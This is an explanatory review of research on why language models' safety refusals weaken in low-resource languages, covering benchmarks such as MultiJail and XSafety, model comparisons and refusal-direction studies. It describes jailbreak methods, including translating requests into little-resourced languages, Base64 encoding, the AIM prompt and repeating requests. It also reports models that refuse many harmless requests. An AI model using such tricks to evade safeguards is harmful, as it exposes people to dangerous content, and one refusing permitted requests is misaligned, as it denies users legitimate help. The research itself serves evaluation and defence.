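Deng and colleagues concluded that speakers of low-resource languages were about three times as likely to encounter unsafe content as speakers of high-resource ones. For ChatGPT, this result depends heavily on Bengali, where 28.3% of replies were unsafe. In Swahili, ChatGPT's rate was 7.9%, the same as in Vietnamese and less than half its rate in Thai. GPT-4's results are more consistent, with a higher unsafe rate in each of the three low-resource languages than in any of the other six. Its Bengali rate of 12.7% is close to the 13.3% that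 Yong and colleagues found using different requests, a different translation method and human annotators, which makes both numbers easier to trust.

Bad translation doesn't explain the gap. When Deng and colleagues replaced the native speakers' translations with machine translations, ChatGPT's average rate of unsafe responses in languages other than English rose only from 10.2% to 11.2%.

The term "unintentional" is slightly misleading, because testers wrote most of these requests to provoke the model. The study therefore shows how the model responds to a harmful question asked plainly in Bengali, but not how often ordinary Bengali speakers run into harmful content. Still, a vulnerable person could easily ask some of these questions. In one example, ChatGPT responded safely to a question about self-harm in English and Chinese but tended to give unsafe replies in Thai and Swahili.

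*All Languages Matter* uses prompts somewhat closer to everyday use. Its benchmark, XSafety, has 2,800 items in each of ten widely spoken languages, divided equally among 14 kinds of problem, including insults, mental health, privacy and crime. ChatGPT's replies were unsafe 1.0% of the time in English and 15.9% on average in the other nine languages. Bengali was worst at 37.4%, followed by Japanese at 21.0% and Hindi at 18.3%. The three other models tested were also least safe outside English.

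XSafety's gap between English and other languages combines several kinds of failure. ChatGPT did worst on multiple-choice questions about physical danger, where a wrong answer reflects missing knowledge rather than a failure to refuse. For the other items, ChatGPT judged whether each reply was safe or unsafe, with no third option for nonsense. Human annotators found 88.5% of its verdicts correct in one sample. The remaining error rate is larger than some of the gaps, which makes a second check by humans more important. In that check, which covered five kinds of problem in eight languages, humans judged 2.3% of ChatGPT's English replies unsafe, compared with between 5.8% and 10.6% in each of the other languages. This confirms the gap for languages such as Hindi and Japanese, but the check did not include Bengali, where the gap had looked largest.

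### Why attackers and ordinary users need different remedies

A bad answer to a question about self-harm in Swahili harms the person who asked, while an attacker's requests harm other people. The Swahili speaker's risk depends on how the model behaves in Swahili, but an attacker can look for whichever language best gets past the model's refusals.

On MultiJail, GPT-4 gave unsafe replies to 10.2% of plain requests in the average low-resource language. It gave an unsafe reply in at least one of the three low-resource languages for 22.9% of requests, and in at least one of all nine languages for 27.3%. Adding the AIM jailbreak prompt raised the nine-language rate to 79.1%. This figure is easy to confuse with the 79.0% that Yong and colleagues found using only four languages and no jailbreak text.

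To protect speakers of a language, a developer has to improve the model's ordinary behaviour in that language. A bare refusal is often not enough, because someone in distress needs a sympathetic answer and perhaps a helpline number. It makes sense to begin with widely used languages and to test with questions that native speakers wrote.

The number of people who speak a language hardly matters to an attacker, who can use a language with a few thousand speakers as effectively as Bengali if the model can write it. A developer could translate incoming requests into English and check the translations, or refuse all requests in languages it has not tested. Refusing them all would prevent much misuse but leave honest speakers of those languages without service.

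More safety training in low-resource languages is also less effective against attackers who use a jailbreak prompt such as AIM than against plain requests. When the prompt included AIM, ChatGPT was about equally unsafe in high-resource and low-resource languages, so language was no longer the main weakness. Deng and colleagues had ChatGPT generate 50 English training examples and translate them into the nine other languages. Of these examples, 30% were unsafe requests with suitable replies. Training on all 500 cut ChatGPT's unsafe rate from 10.2% to 4.0% on plain requests, but only from 80.9% to 60.0% on requests with AIM.

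The treatment also made the model less useful to ordinary users. As Deng and colleagues raised the share of unsafe requests in the training examples from 0% to 100%, the share of safe replies rose from 60% to 91%, but accuracy on two tests of language understanding and common sense fell from 47% to 35%. Each test had only 180 questions. Deng and colleagues suspect that accuracy fell because the training replies were too curt, since most just declined and gave a short reason.

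### Ability that spreads further than safety training

Yong and colleagues explained their results as mismatched generalisation, a concept from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model acquires abilities in areas where nobody has taught it to refuse. Wei and colleagues demonstrated this with Base64, a standard way of encoding text as letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned Base64 in pretraining and gave harmful answers to about a third of the encoded requests. The weaker GPT-3.5 did so only 3% of the time, because it usually couldn't read them.

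Applied to languages, the idea predicts that harmful answers will be most common in languages a model has learned fairly well but in which it has not learned to refuse. In English, the model refuses harmful requests. In a language it barely knows, it fails to refuse but can't produce much harmful content either. GPT-4's results fit this pattern, with Zulu between these extremes, where harmful answers are most common, and Guarani closer to the languages the model barely knows.

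Deng and colleagues tested three smaller models that make the prediction easier to check. Llama 2 Chat had safety training but was weak in many languages. Vicuna had no specific safety training. SeaLLM's developers had trained it in several South-East Asian languages, including Thai, but not in Swahili. These are their replies to plain requests from MultiJail:

| Model | Language | Unsafe | Safe | Invalid |
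|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | English | 0.6% | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 Chat | Bengali | 1.3% | 58.1% | 40.6% |
| Vicuna | English | 57.1% | 37.8% | 5.1% |
| Vicuna | Bengali | 23.5% | 1.9% | 74.6% |
| SeaLLM | Thai | 4.4% | 93.7% | 1.9% |
| SeaLLM | Swahili | 30.5% | 5.4% | 64.1% |

Llama 2 Chat gave almost as few unsafe replies in Bengali as in English. But four in ten of its Bengali replies were incoherent or irrelevant, so it probably avoided some unsafe replies only because it couldn't answer competently. Vicuna was fluent in English but had few safeguards. Its unsafe rate in Bengali was less than half its English rate, which would make it look safer in Bengali if only harmful answers were counted, but it hardly ever gave a safe reply in Bengali.

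More recent models can also seem safer in lower-resource languages than they are. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports that four small models could state the harmful aim of 99.2% of English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of requests in four lower-resource languages. Their average harmfulness fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in those languages. Of 200 sampled harmless replies in Chinese and Hindi, only 40% were genuine refusals. About half either declined because of the language or failed to give a usable answer.

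Some models are fluent but unguarded in African languages too. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives an example in which a Mistral model complied with a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili. The same paper reports that AfriqueQwen, a model for African languages, often answered harmful instructions even in English, so a model can learn a language without learning to refuse harmful requests reliably in any language.

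Shen and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing Llama 2 before and after safety training. Before training, the model's relevant replies were harmful 77.4% of the time in high-resource languages and 80.4% in low-resource ones, a gap of three points. After Meta's own safety training, the rate fell to roughly a third in high-resource languages but only to 57.0% in low-resource ones. The gap therefore widened because safety training helped some languages much more than others, as mismatched generalisation predicts.

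Similarly, *All Languages Matter* found that telling ChatGPT to think in English before replying in the user's language cut its rate of unsafe responses from 16.8% to 9.7% across Chinese, French, Japanese and Russian. ChatGPT had evidently learned to refuse many of these requests but did not always do so when they came in another language. The instruction helped a great deal in Russian but very little in Japanese.

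A lack of safety examples in low-resource languages does not seem to be the only cause of the gap, since adding translated examples did not close it. When Shen and colleagues trained Llama 2 on safety data in several languages at once, the rate of harmful replies fell by 20 points in high-resource languages but by only 10 in low-resource ones. They also trained a multilingual reward model, which picked the better of two replies 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones. The latter is no better than chance, so training against the reward model could hardly teach Llama 2 to refuse in those languages.

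Shen and colleagues blame the shortage of pretraining text in low-resource languages. That would help explain why ChatGPT, which already handled its nine languages fairly well, gained so much from 500 examples. But when they repeated the safety training on a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining, the harmful rate was 2.4 points lower in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap did not narrow.

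## Whether newer models still show the gap

In 2023 GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 53% of test requests in Zulu. OpenAI has replaced that model several times since, and studies from 2026 differ on how much of the gap remains. One found that several commercial models fail most often in English. Another tested ten models on harmful requests in 78 low-resource languages and found average failure rates of 22% to 44% on requests that the same models had handled safely in English.

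### What would count as a durable fix

A fix counts as durable only if the failure rate stays low in later models. A smaller safety gap is weaker evidence, because the gap also shrinks when a model gets worse in English. For example, a model that answers 30% of harmful requests in both English and Zulu has no gap but is unsafe in both.

A low rate of harmful responses is little evidence that a model is safe if the model fails to understand the requests, as GPT-4 often did in Hmong, or also refuses harmless ones.

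The most convincing evidence would come from giving the same requests to one developer's models year after year and grading the replies the same way. Published tests rarely do this. MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful requests in ten languages that Deng and colleagues released in 2023, comes closest because other researchers keep reusing it.

### Commercial models on the MultiJail requests

The largest reuse of MultiJail is *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* by Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University. They tested 16 commercial models from five families, each at up to four sampling settings, for a total of 61 configurations. Sampling settings control how randomly a model picks each token. Each configuration answered every request ten times in each language, which produced 1.9 million replies.

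GPT-5.2 graded the replies on a scale from 5, for a clear refusal, to 1, for step-by-step help. The researchers counted only grades of 4 and 5 as safe, so a refusal that included some useful detail was a failure. The table gives the range of failure rates within each model family, with all ten languages combined.

| Family | Failure rate | Safest model | Least safe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.3–4.4% | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
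| DeepSeek | 2.9–3.0% | Only one tested | Only one tested |
| GPT | 4.2–6.6% | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o mini |
| Gemini | 3.5–11.8% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash (preview) |
| Grok | 5.3–28.1% | Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning |

Deng and colleagues' 2023 results for plain requests work out to unsafe reply rates of about 5.5% for GPT-4 and 9.2% for GPT-3.5 across the same ten languages. OpenAI's small, cheap models are therefore now about as safe on these requests as its best model was then. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different graders and definitions of an unsafe reply.

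Newer models were not always safer. Claude 3 Haiku did better than its successor, Claude Haiku 4.5, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did much better than Gemini 3 Flash. Sampling settings can't explain this, since changing them moved Gemini 3 Flash's rate by only about one point. These rates combine all the languages, so they don't show whether the later models got worse in Swahili or in English. Still, they give reason to doubt that a model's successor will keep its low rate.

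More surprisingly, 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Counted by model, six of 16 failed most often in English, and four of those six are versions of Grok. GPT models mostly followed the older pattern and often failed most in Swahili or Javanese.

Grok answered unsafely 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali, its safest language. The gap is reversed mainly because Grok did so badly in English. Even its Bengali rate was higher than the overall rate of any configuration in the other four families.

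Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 53 configurations on part of XSafety, the benchmark from *All Languages Matter*. Again, 22 configurations failed most often in English, but they included eight fewer Grok configurations and eight more GPT ones. The reversal therefore isn't limited to MultiJail, but which models show it depends on the requests, so a single benchmark isn't enough to describe any one model as safest outside English.

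### Separating the model from the request and the language

A plain failure rate mixes several causes. The model may be unsafe in general, the request may be hard to handle in any language, or something may go wrong with one request in one language. Zhang and colleagues separated these causes with item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Here the models are the students and the harmful requests are the questions:

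P(safe) = σ( α [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

As before, σ turns any number into a probability.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | How safe the model is in general |
| δ | How much safer or less safe this model is in this language |
| β | How hard the request is to handle safely in English |
| γ | How much harder the language makes requests in general |
| τ | How much harder this request is in this language, beyond what β and γ predict |
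| α | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones |

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition. Suppose a model has θ = 1 and a request has β = −1 and α = 2. In English, the bracket equals 1 − (−1) = 2, and the chance of a safe reply is σ(4), or 98%. If the same request is in Swahili, with δ = −0.3, γ = 0.2 and τ = 0, the bracket falls to 0.7 − (−0.8) = 1.5, and the chance is still 95%. But if τ is 1.5 for this request in Swahili, the bracket is zero and the chance drops to 50%.

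A developer who looked only at the average for Swahili could easily miss such requests. According to the fitted values, they are most common in the languages with the least text. τ exceeded the language's general effect for 44% of requests in Javanese and 34% in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Requests about concrete matters such as theft and weapons tended to have higher τ values than requests about discrimination.

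The models were also less consistent in low-resource languages, where they more often gave a safe reply on one attempt and an unsafe one on the next. An attacker can exploit this by repeating the request.

The formula predicts quite well. When the researchers fitted it without one language and then predicted that language's results, it scored 0.875 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. But it can't explain why a model has a given δ or τ, so it can't distinguish a model that declines because it doesn't understand Javanese from one that is safe in Javanese.

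### Checking for incomprehension and bad translations

Zhang and colleagues therefore checked whether Grok's safe replies outside English were just failures to understand. They had GPT-4.1 mini look for replies in which Grok said it couldn't read the language or asked for a translation. Only 2.2% did. Correcting for them changed the failure rates by less than one point, and the rate in English stayed six to nine points above the rate in each low-resource language. They also read 300 pairs of requests and replies from configurations that did worst in English. Typically, the English reply gave detailed help and the low-resource reply was a short refusal.

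They ran the audit mainly on Grok because it was the only family that showed signs of incomprehension. That choice seems reasonable for Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, but it may not be for languages with less text. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compares six models on 400 English prompts and their translations into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, with human labels for both comprehension and harm. Most models refused less often and gave more harmful answers in the two African languages. When models understood little, they appeared safe mostly because they failed to engage with the prompt.

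Some of the test items were faulty too. Native speakers who rated the Chinese, Thai and Bengali versions of all 315 MultiJail requests found 40 of the 945 translations poor or unintelligible and another 66 noticeably flawed, or 11% in total, although the translators were supposedly also native speakers. One translation turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car", and another turned a request about drugging a drink into one about stealing it. Explaining how to warm up a car is harmless, but such an item can still add to the measured gap.

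Bad translations distorted individual items more than the overall result. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but six severe mistranslations were among the most extreme values. Other extreme items had perfect translations, but for 12 of 30 such items, native speakers thought the idea was foreign to their culture or less threatening in it. For example, a slur specific to the United States may mean little in Thai.

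GPT-5.2 also rated 45 of the 315 English originals as benign or mostly harmless, including a question about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card. When GPT-4 or Claude fails on 4% of MultiJail, many of those failures may be responses to requests that a model should answer.

### Ten models in 79 languages

MultiJail's low-resource languages, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, are all widely spoken. *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) included languages with far fewer speakers, testing ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. The average bypass rate ranged from 21.9% for the most resistant model to 44.4% for the least resistant.

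These rates are conditional. For each model, they take only the requests that it handled safely in English and give the share to which it replied unsafely after translation:

bypass rate = (safe in English and unsafe in translation) / (safe in English)

The advantage is that a request that the model would answer in any language doesn't count as a translation-based jailbreak. The disadvantage is that the measure ignores requests that become safer in translation. Here is an invented example with 1,000 requests, in which the overall failure rates are close to Grok's in English and Bengali:

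| | Unsafe in translation | Safe in translation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 60 | 720 | 780 |
| Unsafe in English | 60 | 160 | 220 |

The model fails on 22% of requests in English and only 12% in translation, so the safety gap is minus 10 points. Its bypass rate is still 60 out of 780, or 7.7%. Those 60 requests matter to an attacker, but reading 7.7% as a safety gap would wrongly suggest that the model is less safe in translation. The bypass rate would not show the English reversal that Zhang and colleagues reported.

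The choice of measure probably can't explain rates as high as Migone's, though. A model with a bypass rate of 21.9% must be less safe in translation than in English unless it fails on at least 18% of the English requests. For a bypass rate of 44.4%, that threshold is 31%. Some models may fail that often in English, but it's unlikely that all ten do.

The ranking of the models is much less certain. Migone calculated the bypass rates with three conditioning schemes, all meant to estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank between them even though the replies were the same. This can happen because a cautious model handles almost every English request safely, so the hardest requests stay in its calculation. A weaker model fails those requests in English, which removes them from its calculation and can make its bypass rate look better. Comparing both models only on requests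 that both handled safely in English could reverse their order.

Bad translations cause a further problem, because translation software sometimes produces repeated words or fragments in languages with little text. The ten models broadly agreed on which language families were riskiest, but Migone found that this shared order was confounded with how often the translations had failed in this way. Some families may therefore look dangerous partly because the software translates into them badly. Differences between models in the order of the families held up in all of Migone's checks, which makes sense because every model received the same garbled requests.

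Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) attributed the differences between language families to how much data exists for each, after finding that word order had no meaningful effect. But languages with little data also tend to get worse translations, so it is hard to tell whether the differences come from the amount of data or the quality of the translations.

Welo Data stands to gain if developers decide they need more multilingual training data for AI. The company, a division of Welocalize, supplies such data, according to MultiLingual's *Welo Data Research Finds LLM Safety Does Not Reliably Transfer Across Languages*. Welo Data (2026) lists Migone as the company's vice-president of research and innovation. However, the paper discloses that its model ranking is unstable and that its language ranking may reflect bad translations, which a paper written purely to sell data would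 probably have left out.

Welo Data (2025) announced what appears to be the same research in November 2025, 11 months before the paper came out, so the ten models probably date from 2025 or earlier. MultiLingual reports a total of 210,000 model-prompt pairs, or about 266 prompts per language if every model received every prompt.

### The government institutes' ten languages

The joint exercise by government institutes found a smaller gap than Migone did. Vij and colleagues report that the share of acceptable replies in every language was within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the share in English. On average, 85.1% of one chatbot's replies were acceptable, as were 73.7% of the other's. These figures are more trustworthy than most because human annotators made the final judgment on each reply.

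The two chatbots were Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both from 2024, and the report doesn't identify which results came from which model. The results are a useful record of open models from that year but weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

Results also varied widely around the averages. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest, and at least one chatbot gave acceptable replies only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. In Swahili, the two chatbots differed by up to 31 points within a single category of harm, so the choice of model could matter more than the choice of language. Privacy was an exception to the usual pattern, with English replies about 8 points worse than the best other language for one chatbot and 14 for the other.

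An acceptable reply had to be relevant as well as safe, so a model could also lose points for incompetence. Asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was someone's biological parent, one model called him a film star, switched to English and went on to discuss Reese Witherspoon's birthplace. That reply reveals no private information, but it isn't evidence of a working safeguard.

### Why the results disagree

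The choice of languages probably explains most of the disagreement, as the results for Anthropic's models suggest. On MultiJail, none of the Claude configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested failed more than 4.4% of the time across the ten languages combined.

In Zulu and Yoruba, the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 did far worse, although it seldom failed in English. *Same Outcome, Different Evidence* (2026) gives the share of 105 harmful tasks on which translation produced a successful attack:

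| Model | English | Zulu | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 3.8% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.9% | 26.7% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.0% | 31.4% | 52.4% |

These rates for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-Max are close to Migone's, even though a different group measured them with different requests. GPT-4o, the oldest of the three models, has the lowest rates. Mismatched generalisation could explain this if GPT-4o understands Zulu and Yoruba less well than the newer models. In that case, better language skills would have made the newer models more dangerous, in the way GPT-4's results in Hmong suggested.

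MultiJail's age may also make newer models look safer than they are. Its requests have been public since 2023, so developers could have trained on them or on similar ones. This is only a possibility, but MultiJail is the best-known test of multilingual safety, and it has probably had some influence on how developers train models for multilingual safety.

Not every test in Zulu finds a large gap. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu, using both automated tests and native speakers. Single translated requests "proved ineffective", and conversations of several turns worked better. The first finding is hard to reconcile with a success rate of 27% in Zulu for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The studies may have tested different versions of Claude, and may have set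 different standards for success, which can greatly affect the measured rate when replies are vague.

Requests also differ in how much jailbreak text surrounds them. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute, compared English and Korean prompts. Experts wrote and translated 1,235 tasks about weapons, political violence, crime and leaks of sensitive information. Many of the prompts used role-play, emotional appeals or disguised wording. Korean versions generally drew less harmful content than English ones. When the researchers removed these tricks and asked directly, closed models were still slightly safer in Korean, but open models became less safe in Korean than in English. Tricks refined in English apparently lose some of their effect in translation, so a test that relies on them can hide a gap that plain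 requests would reveal.

The distinction between open and closed models also appears in *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which covers 59 languages. It reports that translated requests got past the safeguards of Olmo, Gemma and two Apertus models, all open, 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the English originals. Llama, also open, failed most often in English, so this reversal isn't confined to commercial models. Some of the strictest models had low failure rates because they refused too much. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, refused 32% to 45% of harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones. Only a few models, including Qwen3.5-27B on one of the two test sets, gave few harmful answers and few needless refusals.

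The choice of grader matters less, at least for the large gaps. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, GPT-4o mini's failure rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7%, and the worst Grok configuration's rose from 28.8% to 32.7%. An error of three or four points could create or erase a small gap, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's failure rates of 27% in Zulu and 42% in Yoruba would still be unsafe.

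The age of the models also does not explain why Zhang and colleagues reached such a different result from Migone. Both studies seem to cover models from about the same period, but they use different languages and measures. Most plausibly, many commercial models now show a small or even reversed gap in widely spoken languages that the standard benchmarks cover, such as Bengali and Swahili, but still show a large gap in languages that those benchmarks leave out.

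Almost all of this evidence concerns the language of the request, but newer models also read web pages, which can be in any language. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* describes ten models that received harmful requests in English and opened a web page either in English or in translation. Closed models refused 49.1% of the time after reading English pages and 43.2% after reading translated ones. The refusal rate fell from 21.6% to 14.1% for smaller open models but rose slightly for medium-sized ones. A developer who tests safety by translating only the requests would miss this effect.

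### Scores by language in developers' reports

The newest models with results above are months behind the best available. Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 were all released later. For models this new, the earliest figures can come from a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's safety tests at release. A system card is more useful for this question if it gives results for each language instead of only one combined score.

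The industry acknowledges the problem in general terms. In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an association founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). The brief warns that safety training can degrade outside English, particularly in low-resource languages and in prompts that mix languages. It also names dialects and unusual scripts as weak points. One of its examples is the government institutes' exercise, whose chatbots were already two years old.

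A combined score can easily hide a failure in one language. Suppose a model answers 1% of harmful requests in nine languages and 40% in Zulu. If the test has equally many requests in each language, the combined failure rate is 4.9%. If the developer weights languages by traffic and Zulu makes up 0.1% of it, the combined rate is 1.04%, which almost anyone would read as no problem. On the S-Eval benchmark, according to Mustafa and Wu, safety scores fell from 55.85% in Chinese to 46.15% in Swahili, a difference that a single average would hide.

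Independent tests have the same weakness. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares each model's safety score in English with its overall score across four languages, including English. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall, a difference of 0.12. This understates the gap because English makes up a quarter of the overall score. The other three languages average (4 × 0.53 − 0.65) / 3 = 0.49, which is 0.16 below English.

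The most encouraging recent results for leading models come from the same test, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored 1.00 in English and 1.00 overall across the four languages. Rounding could hide a loss of at most about 2% in any one language. Four languages are too few to draw conclusions about Zulu or Yoruba, but the results show that a strong model can keep its safeguards outside English.

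Combining harmful and harmless requests in one score can also make models with opposite problems look alike. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) describes two small models from 2024 with such problems. Llama 3.1 refused 97.5% of unsafe prompts in English but only 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish. Qwen2.5 refused unsafe prompts about as reliably in every language, but it refused 6.4% of safe prompts in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in other languages. Llama needed more safety training outside English, while Qwen needed to get better at recognizing safe prompts.

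Developers could avoid these problems by including a table in each new model's system card that lists, for each language, the number of requests, the share of harmful requests the model answered and the share of harmless ones it refused. Comparing the tables would show whether an improvement in Zulu lasts. Outside groups could also see which languages the developer hadn't tested and start with those.

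## Why English safety training reaches some languages and not others

A table of failure rates by language would show a developer that a model answers harmful requests in Zulu, but not why. The cause matters because a model can fail at three different points, and a fix for one may not help with the others.

### Three points of failure

To refuse a harmful request in Amharic, a model has to understand the request, recognize that it is harmful, and act on that recognition. If it doesn't understand the request, it usually produces nonsense or writes about something else. If it understands but fails at either of the later steps, it gives a fluent harmful answer, and researchers have to look inside the model to tell which step failed.

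| Point of failure | What a tester sees | Repair it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not understand the request | Garbled or irrelevant replies | More pretraining text in the language, perhaps also a better way of splitting its words into tokens |
| It understands but does not register harm | Fluent harmful answers | Labelled examples of harmful and harmless text in the language |
| It registers harm but does not refuse | Fluent harmful answers | An adjustment that makes the model act on a signal it already has |

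Older open models very often failed to understand prompts in low-resource languages. Shen and colleagues found that Llama 2, after Meta's safety training, gave relevant replies to 90.8% of harmful prompts in five high-resource languages, but to only 36.8% in Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu. Some newer models still have the problem. For *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues had native speakers read replies from four models. Qwen2.5 often corrupted the Amharic script, and it drifted into French, Wolof or Yoruba when the prompt was in Twi, a language of Ghana.

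Improving only a model's comprehension of a language can make the model more dangerous, as GPT-4's replies in Hmong suggested. Extra language training may even damage existing safeguards. A review of 50 studies by Lemofouet and colleagues describes an experiment by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which training a safe model on a new language made it less safe, although all the training text was harmless.

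### The refusal direction

To see whether a model registers harm, researchers compare its hidden states. They give the model a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the hidden state *h*(*x*) at the end of each prompt *x*, and average each set. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

*r* = average *h* over harmful prompts − average *h* over harmless prompts

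Dividing *r* by its length gives a direction *v* of length 1. The projection of a new prompt onto this direction is a single number, which can serve as a harm score:

*s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *v*

Each hidden state in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 has 3,584 numbers, but this invented example uses two. If the hidden states average (5, 5) for harmful English prompts and (1, 2) for harmless ones, then *r* is (4, 3), its length is 5, and *v* is (0.8, 0.6).

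| Prompts | Average hidden state | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| English, harmful | (5, 5) | 7.0 |
| English, harmless | (1, 2) | 2.0 |
| Language A, harmful | (3, 3) | 4.2 |
| Language A, harmless | (0, 1) | 0.6 |
| Language B, harmful | (2, 1) | 2.2 |
| Language B, harmless | (1, 2) | 2.0 |

If the model refuses when the score is above 4.5, halfway between the English averages, it will answer typical harmful prompts in both other languages. In language A, the harm score still separates the two sets clearly, so lowering the cutoff to 2.4 would fix the problem. In language B, the averages are almost the same, so a new cutoff would help only if the scores of individual prompts stayed very close to them.

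This measurement assumes that the model understood the prompts, and it mixes harm with refusal. In English a model refuses nearly all the harmful prompts, so the difference between the averages reflects both the harm it detects and the refusal it is about to give. Other researchers have found that models encode the two separately. That may be why some papers call *r* a refusal direction and others a harmfulness direction, although they calculate it in much the same way.

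### Languages that share the English direction

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, computed the refusal direction in 14 languages for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, from machine translations of the same English prompts. The directions were roughly parallel across languages. This is the strongest evidence that English safety training can reach other languages through a shared internal signal. Similarly, English preference tuning reduced toxicity in Spanish by acting on neurons that both languages use.

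However, all of the 14 languages except Yoruba have a lot of text. In Yoruba, the models failed to refuse between 57% and 83% of harmful prompts, compared with at most 10% in English. Before computing each direction, Wang and colleagues also dropped the harmful prompts that a model was unlikely to refuse. In Yoruba, this leaves only the minority of prompts on which the model behaved most as it does in English, so the method is more likely to find a shared direction.

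If the direction is shared, something else must explain why the models refuse less outside English. Wang and colleagues point to poorer separation between harmful and harmless prompts. They measured it with the silhouette score, which is near 1 when two groups form tight, distant clusters and near 0 when they overlap. English scored highest in all three models. But better separation evidently doesn't guarantee more refusals. Llama separated the prompts better in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), yet it failed to refuse 83% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German.

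*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Bashkir is a Turkic language of Russia, and Tajik is closely related to Persian.

| Language | Class in Joshi and colleagues' scheme | Harmful prompts not refused | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 4.9% | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 3 | 24.7% | 0.169 |
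| Yoruba | 2 | 61.5% | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 1 | 92.0% | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 1 | 87.9% | 0.046 |

Only Belarusian had a direction close to the English one. Belarusian has about 5 million native speakers, far fewer than Yoruba's 47 million, but it closely resembles Russian, which has plenty of text. Tajik also has a well-resourced relative, Persian, and speakers of the two can largely understand each other, but Tajik is written in Cyrillic and Persian in the Arabic script. A different script may be enough to prevent the model from applying what it learned in one language to a close relative.

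These rates overstate harmful compliance because they count every reply that isn't a refusal, including nonsense. In Belarusian, the model failed to refuse about 24% of the prompts but gave a harmful answer to only 16%. It is also unclear whether the difference between the Tajik and English directions causes the low refusal rate or results from it. When a model refuses almost nothing in Tajik, the Tajik average contains hardly any refusal signal, so its direction would differ from the English one whether or not the model detects harm.

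### Is the harm signal still there?

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto computed one direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in other languages, including Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. They used the same three models as Wang and colleagues.

For most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This was true even in languages where the models seldom refused, but the harmful prompts' scores had shifted downwards, as in language A above. When Aziz and colleagues artificially strengthened the harm signal, Qwen refused more harmful prompts in low-resource languages, but it needed a larger boost than in English or German. This suggests that the harm signal was often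 too weak to trigger a refusal.

Their harmless prompts, however, were easy to distinguish from the harmful ones. The harmful set contained blatant requests for weapons or malware, while the harmless set contained everyday instructions on unrelated subjects, so a system could separate the two by topic or wording without detecting harm. Aziz and colleagues also tried harmful prompts from MultiJail and an Indonesian safety benchmark. The best version for Gemma still classified over 90% correctly, but the harmless prompts were the same easy kind.

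Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, used harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. They trained a simple classifier on Qwen2.5's hidden states for English prompts and applied it unchanged to nine other languages. The table gives the chance that the classifier scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.

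| Language | Unrelated harmless prompts | Look-alike harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
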